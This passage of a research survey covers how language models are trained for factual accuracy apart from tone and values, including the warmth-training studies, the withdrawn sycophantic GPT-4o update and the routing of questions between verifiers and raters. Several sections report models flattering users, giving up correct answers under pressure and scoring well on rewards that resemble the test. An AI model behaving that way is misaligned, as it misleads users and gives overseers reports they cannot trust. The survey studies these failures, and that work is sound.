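R1's scores at successive stages show a similar pattern in a much larger model. The stage that used only reasoning problems raised its AlpacaEval score from 50.1% to 55.8% but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 77.0% to 73.2%. The final stage, which added preference rewards, raised its AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6% and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6% to 92.3%. That jump may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which made the reward resemble the test.

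R1's results also provide some evidence that reasoning training helps models answer factual questions. During the reasoning-only stage, its score on SimpleQA rose from 17.8% to 28.2%. Part of this gain may have been recovery from the first round of fine-tuning, since DeepSeek attributes a temporary fall in R1's maths scores to the small number of examples in that round.

In another small model, maths training did little for open-ended answers. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares training on 10,000 open-ended prompts with training on 5,000 of those prompts plus 5,000 maths problems. The mixture raised the average maths score from 49.8 to 51.9, but the average score for open-ended answers fell from 31.1 to 30.7. Skills may not carry over reliably even between checkable tasks. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that RLVR consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning in maths but had little advantage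 in programming.

These comparisons provide little evidence about factual accuracy in long answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure which answer an LLM judge prefers, and SimpleQA consists of questions about single facts. A model could improve on all of them and still include invented details in a biography.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) makes open-ended tasks checkable by turning them into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check which option the policy picks. This removes the need for a reward model during training, but the quality of the check depends on where the answer key comes from. If the "correct" option is the answer that a rater preferred, the program is checking whether the policy agrees with the rater, who may have chosen a well-written answer that is factually wrong.

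## Asking the public about style, tone and values only, 2023 onward

If programs and fact checkers judge whether answers are correct, developers need to ask people only about other matters, such as how an answer should sound or how a model should handle a dispute about values. From 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and academic researchers asked large groups of people such questions. Accuracy was hard to separate from these questions because people asked for it and because models trained to have a more pleasant tone sometimes became less accurate.

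### Principles that the public wrote

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model partly on AI judgments of which answer better fits a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which members of the public supplied the principles.

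The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet, such as keeping up with current events, which left 275 statements.

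Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

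*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects a large group that votes differently from the rest, but it does little for a minority spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement, the statement still scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9).

The participants didn't vote on matters of fact, but they wanted accuracy. Their constitution favours truthful answers and discourages giving information without high confidence that it is valid. It also favours the friendliest answer. Huang and colleagues didn't rank the principles, which left the model to choose when a friendly answer and a truthful one differed. The model also had to judge which answer was truthful, because the public set accuracy as a goal but supplied no way to check it.

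The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 85.6% on school maths problems, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the Anthropic model. These scores suggest that the public's principles did not reduce the model's knowledge, though neither test measures whether it writes accurate long answers. The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

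The principles did affect which facts users got. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. Huang and colleagues linked this to the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity and its weaker warnings against sounding condescending. They had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any particular principle.

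### Rating whole answers

Two later projects asked people about actual answers. For PRISM, a 2024 dataset, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they wanted from language models, and most of them then talked to several models and rated the replies. The researchers asked for some conversations to be about values or controversial subjects, but in others people could raise anything, including questions of fact. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that longer answers in this dataset got higher ratings.

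In August 2025, OpenAI reported a survey on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people ranked alternative answers to prompts on value-laden subjects, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those the document implied. The rankings mostly agreed, and where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages of the document and left others alone. The choice of prompts excluded most plain factual questions, but people still ranked whole answers, so a claim they believed to be false could lower an answer's rank.

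### Correcting votes for length and formatting

Another approach is to let people vote on everything and then subtract the effect of style. Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, introduced "style control" in August 2024. Its developers added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models, and each d is the difference between their answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages. The regression estimates both the scores and the weights w from the votes. The adjusted leaderboard lists only the scores, which estimate how often each model would win if the answers were alike in these four ways. Length had by far the largest weight. GPT-4o mini, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, fell in the ranking.

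Suppose one model's answers beat another's 60% of the time, a lead of 0.4 in log-odds. If length accounts for 0.3 of this in the regression, the adjusted lead is 0.1, and the first model would win only about 52% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

This adjustment can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured. Suppose two answers have the same length and format, but one gives the wrong date in a confident tone. All four measured differences are zero, so any votes won by the confident tone count toward the model's score as if they were for quality. The developers could add a term for assertiveness, which misled the raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues, but they would first need to measure it in every answer. Persuasiveness as a whole is harder to subtract, because good reasons are persuasive too. Similarly, if longer answers tend to contain more useful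 facts, the length term removes some of the credit for those facts.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found a comparable loss with LLM judges. GPT-5.5 often preferred the answer with citations even when both answers had the same content, choosing it in 85.8% of such pairs on one dataset. Telling judges to ignore citations largely removed this preference, and they still picked correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time. But stricter instructions also made them call a tie when both answers were correct and one explained its reasoning more completely, a difference human annotators could see. A two-step procedure worked better. It first stripped the citations from both answers while recording what support each gave, then compared what was left. This restored 96.5% to 100% of the judges' ability to pick the better answer, but required a second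 call to the model.

### Training models to sound warmer

Style control tries to stop style from affecting judgments of quality. A separate question is whether training can change a model's style without affecting its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version with an extra control and a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

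The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared the fine-tuned version with the original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four, by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Starting error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average for plain questions, and seems to describe the worse combinations of model and context.

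The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives the example of two models asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model replied that there are many differing opinions.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school maths, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an average increase of 7.0 points.

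The most important control was to fine-tune models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The preprint covers two such models, and the *Nature* version adds GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions tested. So fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself make models inaccurate. The researchers acknowledge, though, that warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

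### A control with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) challenged this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, with a control that the Oxford study lacked. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using ChatGPT's original replies, warm rewrites, or rewrites whose tone suited the subject. The table shows their results on three of the Oxford study's tests, averaged over the three models.

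| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on warm ones. The researchers blame the mismatch between long chats and short test questions.

This doesn't explain why the cold models in the Oxford study kept their accuracy. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies there, while the control here used ChatGPT's original replies. The new study also used about ten times as many conversations. It scored TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, which leaves little room for tact, and the Oxford models had also kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. An experiment with equal numbers of original, warm and cold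 replies would help settle the disagreement.

Other results in the paper suggest that warmth does have some effect. Instructing GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer lowered its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. A mismatch in training data can't explain the drop, because this test involved no training. When instructed to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, the model scored higher on TriviaQA than with any other prompt tried.

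The researchers then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the skills in the tests. Llama 3.1 8B kept its scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA even when every training answer was warm. But with warm answers, all three models' scores fell by 9 to 23 points on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. With a tone suited to each subject, one model's score rose by 20 points and the others' fell by 6 and 8. A warm model may therefore retain the facts but be less likely to state them when someone wants a different answer. The abstract's claim that warmth "is not the root cause" is stronger than the body of the paper, which attributes the damage to both the training data and the tone.

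### What users approve of

A developer who asks people only about tone can still end up with a less accurate model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas by changing its instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were flattering to different degrees. They tested each persona on TruthfulQA while a simulated user kept pushing for another answer. The persona that put accuracy first got 81.9% right, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%.

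The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policies with one of the personas. The policies were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Another 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary model. But the final emails were about equally good whichever persona had helped.

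The discussions were about policies on which people can reasonably disagree, so a split design would rely on preferences in conversations like these. Yet choosing between the accurate persona and the ordinary model by these ratings would have lowered accuracy under pressure by 22 points. More flattery did not raise approval further, so users weren't simply rewarding agreement. The accurate persona was also instructed to point out flaws and hold its ground, and people may have disliked that more than its tone.

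The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how rewarding user approval can contribute to sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

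A thumbs-up covers the whole answer, so the update didn't test what happens when people are asked only about tone. OpenAI didn't publish error rates for the update, so it isn't known how much factual accuracy suffered. But the episode matches the danger of a weighted sum, in which adding a score for approval reduces the influence of the other scores.

### Inseparable, or only entangled

Some kinds of tone can't be separated from accuracy even in principle, and one reading of this evidence is that none can. "You're right" is a claim, and it is false if the user has just said that the earth is flat. An answer that sounds certain about a date the model is unsure of misrepresents how good the model's evidence is. If people ask for agreement or confidence, their request also affects the content.

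Most of what people mean by tone can change without affecting the facts. A model can give 1997 as the year Netflix was founded in a friendly sentence or a curt one. The results with selective instructions and matched training data suggest that models can learn to change tone while staying accurate, and that much of the loss of accuracy comes from how developers currently train them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models pick up the link between warmth and error from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness.

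The link also works in the other direction. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an instruction to put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven more often failed to give users warranted validation. On a smaller set of conversations, two of the four models tested still failed in this way more often when the instruction explicitly allowed warmth.

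This kind of entanglement is a problem for split rewards even if people judge only tone. A developer could keep raters' choices from carrying information about accuracy by showing them pairs of answers with identical facts, but that might not solve it. The warm replies in the Oxford experiment were also supposed to have the same facts as the originals, and the models trained on them still made more mistakes. However, the researchers checked only 50 of the rewrites, so some of the others may have contained new errors. A safer design would keep rewarding accuracy while training for tone, which Ibrahim and colleagues propose but didn't test. Peng and colleagues' results from adding fact checks to a preference score give some reason to expect this to work.

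## Deciding which questions count as settled fact

Before developers can ask people only about tone and values, someone has to decide which questions are about facts. That is easy for a question about the year Netflix began, but harder for "Did the minimum-wage rise reduce employment, and was it worth it?" A verifier that treats that whole question as factual will enforce one side of a political dispute, but if raters vote on all of it, they will be judging employment data that few of them have seen.

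Routing is therefore a judgment that can be wrong, whether it comes from a person, a written rule or, as in RewardAgent, a language model that reads the prompt. Mistakes are hard to notice later because a verifier with the wrong reference answer applies it consistently.

### Four kinds of question

In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. That is a settled fact, and a verifier can check it against public records.

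Whether the rise cost jobs is an open empirical question: it has a correct answer, but the evidence hasn't established it. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage had not changed, and reported no sign of job losses in a 1994 paper. David Neumark and William Wascher used payroll records instead, and concluded in 2000 that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with official employment data that again showed little or no effect.

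"Will unemployment in New Jersey be above 5% next December?" asks for a forecast. Nobody can confirm the answer today, but a developer can score the forecast later, for example by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if unemployment is above 5% and 0.49 if it isn't. Forecasts about causes are harder to score, because decades after a minimum wage increase, economists may still disagree about whether it reduced employment.

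Whether the rise was worth it is a value question. Suppose everyone agreed that it gave 98 workers an extra $1,000 a year each and cost two others jobs that paid $15,000. The gains add up to $98,000 and the losses to $30,000, so someone who counts every dollar equally would approve. Someone else would oppose the rise if they thought a dollar lost by a person out of work matters four times as much as a dollar gained by a person with a job, and neither would be making a factual mistake.

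How much people agree on a question doesn't show whether it is a matter of fact or preference. In 2013, the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked a panel of prominent economists whether a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed and a third disagreed. The Forum also asked whether the benefits were large enough to make the increase desirable, and 47% agreed while only 11% disagreed. A router that measured only agreement would treat the policy judgment as more settled than the effect on jobs.

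A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommends that models separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of presenting "both sides". A split reward could follow the same division. The verifier would check the wage and the date. For the effect on jobs, it couldn't mark "yes" or "no" as correct, but it could check whether the answer describes the studies accurately and claims no more certainty than they support. Raters would judge how the answer addresses whether the rise was worth it.

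### Four tests of whether something is settled

The simplest way to decide whether a question is settled is to check whether a public record contains the answer. This works for wage rates and founding dates, but officials correct their records. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June 2025, and a month later it cut the figure to 14,000. A verifier that still used the first figure would have marked the corrected one wrong.

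Expert agreement can serve as the standard for questions that can't be checked against a record, such as what causes a disease, but it can be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused many of them, and most specialists doubted it for years. In 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. A verifier built on expert opinion in 1985 would have rewarded a model for blaming stress and acid rather than the bacterium.

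Agreement can also weaken without a new consensus replacing it. In a survey of American economists published in 1979, 90% agreed, some with reservations, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. The 2013 panel answered a different question about a particular increase, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a router that relied on the older survey would treat a disputed question as settled.

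Automatic fact checkers mostly rely on agreement among sources, which is unreliable when the sources have copied one another. In 2008, an American student jokingly added to Wikipedia that the coati is also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers and at least one academic book later repeated the name, and Wikipedia editors could then cite some of them as evidence. Five pages that repeat one made-up claim provide no more evidence than a single page, so a checker would have to trace each page to its origin before counting it.

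Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, looks for agreement across opposed groups. Users write notes to correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, and i_n is how helpful the note is to raters of all kinds. The last term accounts for ratings that depend on viewpoint. The algorithm infers a position for each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) from the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. In the published version, a note generally needs an i_n of at least 0.4 to appear under the post.

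Suppose the average rating is 0.5 and raters fall into two camps, with positions of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates note A helpful and everyone in the second rates it unhelpful. Setting f_n to 0.5 reproduces these ratings exactly, so i_n is 0 and the note stays hidden, even if 95 of 100 raters belong to the first camp. Note B gets 90% approval in both camps. Its f_n is 0 and its i_n is 0.4, so it appears.

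This protects against a majority imposing its view, but a true claim can fail the test because one camp rejects it. Courts and state officials confirmed that Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, yet polls in the following years found that most Republicans doubted he had won legitimately. Misconceptions that both camps share can also pass. The test works better for choosing wording that both sides accept than for deciding what is true.

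### What each routing mistake costs

A router can make two mistakes with an empirical question. If it sends an open question to the verifier, the verifier enforces one side. If it sends a known fact to raters, it puts the fact to a vote. Let a be the harm done by the first mistake, b the harm done by the second, and p the probability that the question is settled. The verifier is then expected to do harm of (1 − p) × a and the vote p × b, so the verifier is the better choice when

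p > a/(a + b)

If a is 8 and b is 4, the router should use the verifier for questions that are more than 67% likely to be settled. As many as a third of the questions just above that threshold would be open, and the router would still send them to the verifier.

Besides enforcing an answer or taking a vote, the developer can reward answers that report the evidence accurately and make clear how uncertain it is. This third option lets the developer be stricter about which questions count as settled. It does some harm when used on a settled question, because it makes a known fact look doubtful.

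| Route | Harm if the question is settled | Harm if it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier enforces one answer | 0 | 8 |
| Raters' preferences decide | 4 | 0 |
| Answer reports the evidence and its limits | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, the third route is never worse than a vote, even though the table favors voting by assuming that it does no harm on an open question. The verifier should now decide only when p is above 8/(8 + 1), or 89%. The threshold depends on the subject. If casting doubt on a known drug interaction also did a harm of 8, the threshold would fall to 50%.

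These calculations assume the router's probabilities are right. Suppose it gives each question in a group a 90% chance of being settled, but only 75% of them are. Sending them to the verifier would cause an average harm of 2, compared with 0.75 for the third route. A developer could check for this overconfidence by running the router on what people knew in some earlier year and counting how many of the answers it called settled later changed.

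### Political leanings in reward models trained on facts

A correctness score can affect value questions even when a developer trains it only on settled facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on true and false statements, without human preference ratings. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, and four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims about subjects in Wikipedia, science questions, and a set of obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

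They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 wrote. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it distort the market. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

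The political lean differed by topic. We can estimate it for the fact-trained models by adding each topic's coefficient in the researchers' regression to the overall coefficient. A negative estimate means the models favoured the left-leaning statements. The estimates are −0.23 for labour unions, −0.10 for immigration, −0.07 for climate change, −0.01 for the minimum wage, +0.03 for taxation and +0.15 for the death penalty.

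One possible explanation is that the left-leaning statements contained more true claims. If so, the lean should be strongest where the science is most settled, but it was weaker for climate change than for unions or immigration. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the statements about unions may also contain claims that research could test.

Fulay and colleagues examined two other explanations. The first was that the training data contained political material. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share phrases. To test this, they trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It leaned the same way as the full models on the obvious facts and falsehoods, so wording may explain the result there. It showed no clear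 relationship on the other three datasets.

The right-leaning statements may also be less recognizably partisan than the left-leaning ones. When the researchers had another language model classify the statements, it rated the left-leaning ones 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements expressed conservative views in language more typical of the left.

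The study lacks a control that would show whether training on truth caused the lean. Researchers could train the same Pythia models on the same statements with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled. If the lean remained, it would come from Pythia or from the political statements. Fulay and colleagues also didn't use their reward models to train a policy, so the study doesn't show whether users would have noticed a difference.

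This result gives developers a reason to test a correctness score on pairs of value statements before using it. If the score consistently favours one side, the router must not apply it to value questions, because even a slight bias can change a policy's answers when training rewards it thousands of times.

### The rules that developers have written

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, an AI test that counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. They aimed for the standard of evidence found in scientific articles and Wikipedia. Claims that hold only within a belief system, such as astrology, count as false. This standard suits a test made up mostly of common misconceptions, but it gives little guidance on questions that scientists still dispute.

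In *Truthful AI*, also published in 2021, Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that institutions evaluate AI systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. Their standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Negligence depends on the evidence available at the time, so a model that repeated the stress theory of ulcers in 1975 would have been wrong but not negligent.

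The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) divides questions by type. When asked a question such as whether the earth is flat, the model should give the position with the strongest scientific support. If a user likes anchovy ice cream, the model should respect that taste. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, so the rules treat some value questions as settled too. These rules are defaults, so a business that builds on the model can instruct it to argue for one side.

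The list has no separate category for open empirical questions or forecasts. They fall under a more general rule that the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. In 1985, for example, the bacterial theory of ulcers had growing evidence but little acceptance, and the rule doesn't specify which should count for more.

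One of OpenAI's sample answers shows how a factual dispute can look like a difference in values. When a user asks whether the wealthy should pay higher taxes, the recommended reply gives supporters' and opponents' arguments, including the possibility that wealthy people will move their money abroad. Researchers can measure how much money leaves after a tax rise, and reporting their estimates would be more useful than presenting the claim only as the opponents' view.

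The *Model Spec* also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an 18 August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The model should correct the false premise in "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Economists dispute the premise of "Why did the 1992 rise destroy so many jobs?", so there the model should explain that the evidence is mixed.

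### Testing for political bias

Developers' tests for political bias depend on the same routing decisions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political angles. GPT-5 thinking scores the answers for five faults, such as dismissing the user's viewpoint, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and covering only one side. On a scale where 0 is unbiased, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias, though most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics.

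One-sided coverage counts as a fault only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". The grader therefore has to decide whether a question is open before judging whether an answer is biased. If it wrongly treats a settled question as open, it will penalise a correct answer for leaving out the other side. A developer who used those scores as a reward would then train the model to add false balance.

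Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. The main measure is whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Its grades agreed with GPT-5's on 92% of the answers in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

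Agreement between graders doesn't show that equal treatment is right. Some of the requests are for research that supports a position. If one side has ten sound studies and the other has two, an accurate model will give stronger evidence for the first and may lose points for it. It could earn full marks by leaving out eight studies or exaggerating the two. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but the three measures in this test (even-handedness, mention of opposing views, and refusals) don't include accuracy.

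The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Another approach is to ask users which answers seem slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports on a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Hall suggests that companies could use these perceptions to adjust their models. That makes sense for loaded wording, but if people think an accurate statement is partisan, adjusting it to suit them would let popular opinion decide a factual question.

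### "Truth-seeking" in US government contracts

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets out both. The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

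These principles draw much the same line as a split reward, but the definitions give no way to tell which side a question falls on. A buyer and a supplier could both accept the wording and still disagree about whether the evidence on minimum wages is contradictory. The choice of examples matters too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma but names none associated with the right. OMB's wording of the principle gives no examples.

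The government enforces the principles through its contracts. Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, says the memo's requirements are about transparency, and the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that suppliers must measure and disclose political bias. The memo also directs agencies to review and modify existing contracts, according to Government Executive (2025), and gives them until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies. In a May 2026 letter on purchasing AI, the Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

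Suppliers that must disclose their bias scores have a reason to improve them, so the choice of test may affect models more than the wording of the principles. For example, a test that rewards equal treatment of both sides could encourage false balance on settled questions, even though the order requires accuracy.

### Who has authority over the line

The main objection to routing is that it gives whoever controls the router authority over what counts as true. A company or government could declare a question settled because one answer suits its business or politics. Evans and colleagues warned in *Truthful AI* that political interests might capture the institutions that judge AI statements and use them for censorship and propaganda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a related concern about values. It says that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on OpenAI's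 own view of what is good for society, would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

People still exercise this authority in ordinary RLHF, which has no router. Raters decide whether a false claim should make an otherwise preferred answer lose, and the company chooses and instructs the raters. Nobody has to state that a particular question is settled, so these decisions are harder for outsiders to challenge.

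Publishing the criteria makes them easier to challenge. If a developer states that it counts a medical claim as settled when named professional bodies agree on it, critics can point to a case where those bodies disagree, or object to the choice of bodies. A general promise to follow reliable sources is much harder to test. The criteria can still be biased, and a developer may not follow them, so outsiders would also need to see a sample of the routing decisions.

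A developer can also date each verdict and record the evidence behind it. The June 2025 job figure would then carry the date of the first report, and the router would check for a revision. *DeepFact* treats its labels as provisional in much the same way. But changing a label doesn't change a policy already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the policy or have it look up the current verdict when it answers.

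Appeals let people outside the company report mistakes that its reviewers missed. They work best if people other than those reviewers hear them and the company publishes the result. An appeal should depend on evidence rather than on how many experts support it. For example, nearly all experts would at first have voted against Marshall and Warren's theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

The third route leaves fewer questions on which someone has to impose an answer, but people can exploit it by creating the appearance of disagreement. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that doubt was the industry's product. The link between smoking and cancer was already well established, and the companies needed only enough apparent disagreement to make the question look open. A router that treats every public dispute as a sign of uncertainty would have helped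 them. Someone therefore has to judge whether a dispute rests on new evidence before moving a question from settled to open.

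## Rubrics that mix checkable items with judgment calls, 2025 onward

A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child needs the right dose and wants a clear reply that doesn't cause alarm. A router that sends the whole prompt to one kind of grader leaves either the dose or the tone unchecked. A rubric written for the prompt can list the two as separate criteria, and a developer can choose a different grader for each. Researchers first used such rubrics to test models and began training models with them in 2025.

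### A checklist as a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI computed the reward for an answer as

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight puts the scores for every prompt on the same scale, whether its rubric has 7 criteria or 20.

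Gunjal and colleagues note that RLVR is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, such as "the final answer matches the known one". The formula gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This follows from the definitions and doesn't show that a rubric is as reliable as a program that compares two numbers. In their experiments, a language model, GPT-4o mini, judged every criterion.

A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with rubrics that other language models wrote for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, mostly from a reference answer to each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Compared with training on a judge model's overall mark out of 10, the best rubric method raised the score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

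A smaller experiment shows where such gains come from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with the reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |

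Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best one, and the rubric adds the other 4.2. The judge, GPT-4o mini, also graded the main tests, so some of the improvement there may come from learning which answers it scores highly.

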